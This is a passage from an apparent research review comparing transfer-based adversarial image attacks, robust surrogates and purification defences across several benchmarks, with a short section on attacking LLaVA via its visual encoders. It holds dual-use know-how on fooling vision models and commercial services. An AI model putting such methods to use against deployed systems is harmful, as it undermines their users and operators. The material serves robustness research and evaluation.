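The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues removes some of these problems by running every attack on the same ResNet-50 with common settings. The table averages its results over three convolutional networks, four vision transformers and five defences, excluding the surrogate. GNP is related to PGN and penalises the gradient norm without sampling random neighbours. GRA averages over random neighbours but takes no downhill lookahead step. MEF, which other papers label NCS, is the flat-maximum attack built on neighbourhood conditional sampling. OPS combines image transformations with random perturbations.

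| Attack | Three CNNs | Four transformers | Five defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 49.6% | 22.8% | 31.5% |
| NI-FGSM | 54.9% | 24.7% | 31.4% |
| Direction tuning | 54.4% | 27.8% | 32.4% |
| GNP | 59.5% | 30.1% | 33.6% |
| RAP | 78.9% | 43.1% | 37.6% |
| GRA | 83.3% | 63.0% | 56.6% |
| PGN | 86.8% | 67.3% | 57.8% |
| MEF | 93.6% | 81.6% | 60.3% |
| OPS | 98.7% | 94.8% | 82.0% |

Some gains nearly disappear. Yang and colleagues reported that direction tuning beat NI-FGSM by 12 points with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Its lead is only 1.3 points across the benchmark's 12 targets and defences, and NI-FGSM is ahead on VGG-16. The benchmark isn't an exact replication because its targets differ, but Yang and colleagues chose their settings on the same five targets for which they reported results.

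The gains of PGN and MEF are far too large for such explanations, and they hold on transformers as well as on CNNs. Comparing PGN with GNP and GRA also helps to separate the effects of PGN's components. Across all 12 targets and defences, GNP gains 5.8 points over MI-FGSM, GRA 32.3 and PGN 35.1. GNP and GRA differ from PGN in other details, but the pattern matches the ablation by Ge and colleagues.

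The benchmark does not hold the number of gradient evaluations constant, so it compares PGN, which uses 400, with MI-FGSM, which uses ten. Its second author, Zhijin Ge, is also the first author of the PGN paper, but PGN ranks behind MEF and OPS, so the benchmark does not seem designed to favor PGN.

### Equal copies and equal time

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) did more to match settings in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*. They tested 23 attacks on 5,000 images that four convolutional networks all classify correctly, grouped the attacks by technique and compared each with the most similar attacks.

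They found that MI-FGSM, NI-FGSM and the single-gradient lookahead PI-FGSM all converge within ten iterations and can get worse after that. NI-FGSM led only in the early iterations. In their main results, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, NI-FGSM still beat MI-FGSM by 1.5 to 4.6 points on three CNNs but trailed it by 0.3 points on the transformer ViT-B/16. PI-FGSM beat both on all four models, leading MI-FGSM by 1.9 points on the transformer.

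To find out why, they varied how many earlier gradients determine the jump, from one (PI-FGSM) to 100 (NI-FGSM). Transfer fell as more gradients were included. This supports the view that old gradients are a poor guide, but each extra gradient can also lengthen the jump, which confounded the original comparison of the two attacks too.

Variance tuning does worse when the comparison is even. Zhao and colleagues class it as an image-augmentation attack because it adds random noise before computing gradients. When attacks are transferred from Inception-v3 to ResNet-50, variance tuning succeeds 68.6% of the time with 20 noisy copies, while DIM, which randomly resizes the image, succeeds 65.4% of the time with one copy. With 20 copies, DIM reaches 76.5%. Papers that compared the two at their default settings had drawn the wrong conclusion about which kind of randomness works better.

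Their explanation for this is less convincing. They measured how much each transformation changes the surrogate's score for its top class, and argue that a larger change means more diverse inputs. DIM scores 0.23, variance tuning 0.00009, and Admix, the weakest of the group, −0.035. The measure can be negative, so it seems to average changes in opposite directions. Noise that raises the score as often as it lowers it would then come out near zero, however diverse it was. If the transformations were ranked by the size of the change regardless of sign, Admix would come second instead of last.

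*SoK* argues that the fairest way to compare attacks is to give them equal time. An attacker with half an hour wants the attack that achieves the most in that time, however many iterations it takes. The paper tested 11 attacks on the harder, targeted task, running each once for 100 iterations and once for 30 minutes per batch of images. MIDI-FGSM did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM at equal iterations but better at equal time, because it runs almost twice as fast.

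This matters for attacks with simulated steps because the stronger ones compute many gradients per iteration. But equal time does not automatically favour the simpler attack, because plain attacks often transfer no better when run for longer, as the matched-compute comparisons showed.

The attacker also can't tell from the surrogate when to stop. In the *SoK* experiments, attacks fooled the surrogate models almost immediately, long before success on the target levelled off. Against an adversarially trained Inception-v3, success peaked at about ten iterations, while the surrogate loss kept rising until the end. Choosing the best iteration for a paper's results by checking the target therefore uses information that an attacker without access to the target doesn't have.

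### What if the attacker just picks a better surrogate?

Simulated steps are meant to get more out of a given surrogate, but the attacker can also download a different one. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) show how much difference changing the surrogate can make in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*. Using 500 images that all the models classify correctly, they compared specialised attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 with projected gradient descent (PGD), which is I-FGSM with a random starting point. They then ran PGD on a robust Swin-B, a vision transformer trained on adversarial examples.

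| Attack | Surrogate | ConvNeXt-B (CNN) | ViT-B (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | ResNet-50 | 8.8% | 3.0% |
| MEF | ResNet-50 | 70.6% | 33.8% |
| AWT | ResNet-50 | 65.0% | 39.2% |
| OPS | ResNet-50 | 83.4% | 65.0% |
| PGD | Robust Swin-B | 68.0% | 71.4% |

Changing the surrogate helps PGD about as much as changing the attack to MEF or AWT against ConvNeXt-B, and roughly twice as much against ViT-B. Wang, Zheng and colleagues report an average success rate of 78.5% for PGD with the robust Swin-B as the surrogate, compared with 71.9% for OPS with ResNet-50. PGD's average includes an ordinary Swin-B as a target, which shares the surrogate's architecture and which PGD fools 95.6% of the time. Without that target, the average is 72.8%. Robustness is also not the only quality that matters in a surrogate, since OPS succeeds 92.8% of the time against ViT-B when it uses an ordinary ConvNeXt-B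 instead of ResNet-50.

They take the result as a warning about the test. With a limit of 16 levels, they argue, an attack may succeed by damaging the picture enough to confuse any model, rather than by finding a weakness the models share. This is plausible, given how well larger random noise did against commercial services. It would be good to know how often random noise of 16 levels fools these four targets.

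Their preferred test lowers the limit to 4 levels. Average success over three targets then falls to 2.8% for PGD, 8.1% for AWT, 8.6% for MEF and 14.3% for OPS, all on ResNet-50. The simulated steps in AWT and MEF roughly triple the success of plain PGD, but more than nine out of ten of their examples fail.

MEF succeeds 33.8% of the time on ViT-B in this study and 68.4% on ViT in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, although both studies took their attacks from the same code library, used a ResNet-50 surrogate and allowed perturbations of up to 16 levels. The most likely reason is that they used different pretrained weights. The gap of nearly 35 points is larger than most of the gains that papers in this field report.

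### Robust and half-trained surrogates

Zhao and colleagues' results support using a different surrogate with the same architecture. They ran plain PGD on an ordinary ResNet-50, a robust one, and one that is probably only lightly robust, since it still classifies 96.4% of the clean images correctly.

| Attack on ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 79.6% | 72.7% | 43.6% | 21.2% |
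| PI-FGSM | 92.1% | 87.7% | 66.0% | 33.3% |
| Variance tuning | 95.4% | 92.5% | 67.1% | 35.9% |
| PGD, robust surrogate | 77.7% | 68.7% | 81.1% | 73.3% |
| PGD, lightly robust surrogate | 99.1% | 96.7% | 89.2% | 63.1% |

The lightly robust surrogate beats both simulated-step attacks on every target, by at least 27 points on the transformer, using only one gradient per iteration. The fully robust surrogate is even better on the transformer but slightly worse than an ordinary one on DenseNet-121 and VGG-19. The lightly robust network is therefore a good choice for an attacker who knows nothing about the target.

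Stopping the surrogate's training early is an older version of the same remedy and takes less compute. Zhao and colleagues explain that an undertrained network, like a robust one, has a smoother loss surface. A good surrogate evidently doesn't have to be a good classifier. One of the modified networks in their tests, from an attack called IAA, classifies only 34.9% of the clean images correctly, yet the adversarial examples made with it fool DenseNet-121 99.5% of the time.

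Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, tested robust surrogates on a larger scale. They applied adversarial training to 36 architectures, then chose four small networks as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in an ordinary and a robust version. They attacked 2,000 images and report how many the target still classified correctly, so a lower figure means better transfer.

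| Surrogate | Ordinary targets | Robust targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Robust | 26.6% | 13.2% |

The robust surrogates gain only about 6 points against ordinary targets, compared with 35 against robust targets. Some of the robust targets' errors may be unrelated to the attack, because adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, but that affects both rows equally. The gain on ordinary targets may be smaller than in the other two studies because Awad and colleagues used a stronger attack, MIG, which averages 20 gradients along a path from a black image to the current one. The stronger attack gave the ordinary surrogates a higher baseline.

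### Does a simulated step still help on a robust surrogate?

Adversarial training resembles a model step. AWT temporarily changes the surrogate's weights so that it resists one adversarial image, while adversarial training makes it resist such images in general and keeps the new weights. Awad and colleagues used a version of adversarial training that computes the image and weight gradients in a single backward pass, as BMAT's joint steps do. If both correct the same fault, a model step should add little to a surrogate that is already robust.

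The nearest thing to a test is an experiment by Wang, Zheng and colleagues. They crafted adversarial examples on a robust ResNet-50, with a perturbation limit of 4 levels, and tried them on an ordinary ResNet-50.

| Attack on robust ResNet-50 | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50 (surrogate) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 5.6% | 32.2% |
| MEF | 6.4% | 18.6% |
| AWT | 5.0% | 15.8% |
| OPS | 2.2% | 13.4% |

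On the robust surrogate, MEF beats the plain attack by 0.8 points, or four images out of 500, and AWT loses to it by three images. The advantage both attacks had on an ordinary surrogate is gone, which fits the idea that they have nothing to correct there.

Another possible explanation is that MEF and AWT are poor at attacking a robust network with so small a limit, since they also fool the robust surrogate itself only about half as often as PGD does. Researchers designed and tuned both attacks on ordinary surrogates with a limit of 16 levels. Running MI-FGSM, PGN and AWT on the robust Swin-B at 16 levels, where PGD succeeds about 70% of the time, would be more informative.

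The choice of attack also makes little difference to transfer between robust networks. Across four robust architectures at 4 levels, PGD transfers 5.8% of the time on average, and OPS transfers 5.9% of the time.

### Are the defences a real test?

An average over defended targets can hide that an attack had no effect. One of the adversarially trained networks that Zhao and colleagues tested misclassifies 22.2% of clean images. With an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the network misclassifies 22.1% of the examples from PGD, 22.6% from MI-FGSM and 22.4% from NI-FGSM, so these attacks have no measurable effect. It misclassifies 62.0% of the examples from the robust surrogate.

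Purification defences try to remove the perturbation before classification. DiffPure adds noise and then restores the image with a diffusion model. Wang and colleagues found that it limits the success rate of MI-FGSM to 13.3% and NI-FGSM to 12.7%, below the 15.8% for a single FGSM step. RAP reaches 21.0%, and PGN and MEF reach about 44%. Wide sampling therefore helps against DiffPure, but looking ahead along the momentum doesn't. Zhao and colleagues measured 69.4% for plain PGD on their robust surrogate.

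Results on older purifiers depend heavily on how the researchers set up the defence. Against HGD, a denoising network from 2018, MI-FGSM succeeds 17.9% of the time in the benchmark and 87.5% in the study by Zhao and colleagues. In that study, PGD succeeds 100% of the time against simpler filters, which suggests that the researchers put the purifier in front of the surrogate itself. If so, the adversarial examples only had to survive the purifier, not transfer to another classifier. Against NRP, another purifier, momentum raises the success rate from 42.3% to 58.5% in the benchmark but lowers it from 78.9% to 49.4% in the other study.

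Wang, Zheng and colleagues kept the same classifier behind every purifier to isolate transfer from one purifier to another. With perturbations limited to 4 levels, plain PGD that ignores the purifier succeeded 16.5% of the time on average over eight purifiers. The average rose to 79.5% when they computed the gradients through a fast diffusion purifier and averaged them over its randomness. Success on DiffPure rose from 6.0% to 63.6%, but only to 7.4% when a simple averaging filter replaced the diffusion purifier. The choice of surrogate, which here includes the purifier, again accounted for most of the gain. They did not combine this method with a simulated step.

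On Google's Cloud Vision service, Zhao and colleagues report 55% for PGD, 61% for MI-FGSM, 63% for NI-FGSM, 59% for PI-FGSM and 77% for PGD on the robust surrogate. The two lookahead methods, NI-FGSM and PI-FGSM, are two points above and two points below plain momentum (MI-FGSM), so lookahead shows no clear benefit there.

### Vision-language models

There is hardly any evidence on simulated steps for models that answer questions about images. Wang, Zheng and colleagues attacked LLaVA-1.5-7B, which feeds the output of a visual encoder into a language model. They varied only the encoder, using the standard CLIP encoder and three adversarially trained versions, and limited the perturbation to 4 levels.

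Examples crafted with the standard encoder fooled the systems with robust encoders at most 0.6% of the time. Transfer between robust encoders succeeded 6.0% to 11.8% of the time, not far below the attack's success rate of about 13% with white-box access to the robust systems. All runs used plain PGD, and all systems shared one language model. The results show that robust encoders share weaknesses, but it is an open question whether looking ahead or adapting the weights would exploit them better.

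### One chosen wrong label

A targeted attack must make the target model predict one particular class, which damaging the image alone is unlikely to do. Targeted attacks are therefore a stricter test of whether the surrogate's gradients point in a useful direction.

Looking ahead along the momentum does badly here. Zhao and colleagues report that MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM stayed below 3%, whereas PI-FGSM eventually reached 9.4% on average. Wang, Zheng and colleagues measured 1.6% for MEF, 0.0% for AWT and 11.7% for OPS, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and 16 levels.

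The attacks can probably do better than these last figures suggest. The listed settings give targeted attacks only ten iterations, while the benchmark by Wang and colleagues uses 300 and late-start RAP ran for 400. Wang, Zheng and colleagues attribute the low rates mainly to poor transfer, but AWT hit the chosen class only 13.6% of the time even on its own surrogate, where no transfer is needed. The best evidence that a simulated step can help in targeted attacks is still the improvements that Qin and colleagues found with RAP, and Yuan and colleagues with temporary steps across ten models, though both results come from the attacks' inventors.

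### What can defenders of these methods reply?

Defenders of lookahead attacks can point out that the larger gains keep recurring. Zhao and colleagues repeated their comparison of these attacks on three more surrogates and found consistent patterns. PGN and MEF lead the 27 gradient-based attacks in the benchmark. Wang, Zheng and colleagues, who had no stake in AWT or MEF, found that both raised average success on ordinary networks from 6.2% to about 50%. AWT also beat MEF on ViT-B by 5.4 points, which fits the claim that a model step helps most on transformers. On a defended Inception-ResNet-v2, one of the hardest targets in *SoK*, the two variance-tuning attacks beat the attack that led elsewhere.

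A second reply is that a simulated step can be combined with an image transformation. GGS, AWT and BMAT all improved further when combined with transformations, which suggests that the two remedies correct partly different faults. Most of the evidence for this comes from the papers that introduced the methods, because Wang and colleagues exclude combinations across categories from their benchmark and Zhao and colleagues reduce each attack to its core technique. With the number of gradients held equal, a simulated step would also now have to improve on OPS, which mixes transformations with random perturbations and fools 94.8% of the benchmark's transformers without a simulated step.
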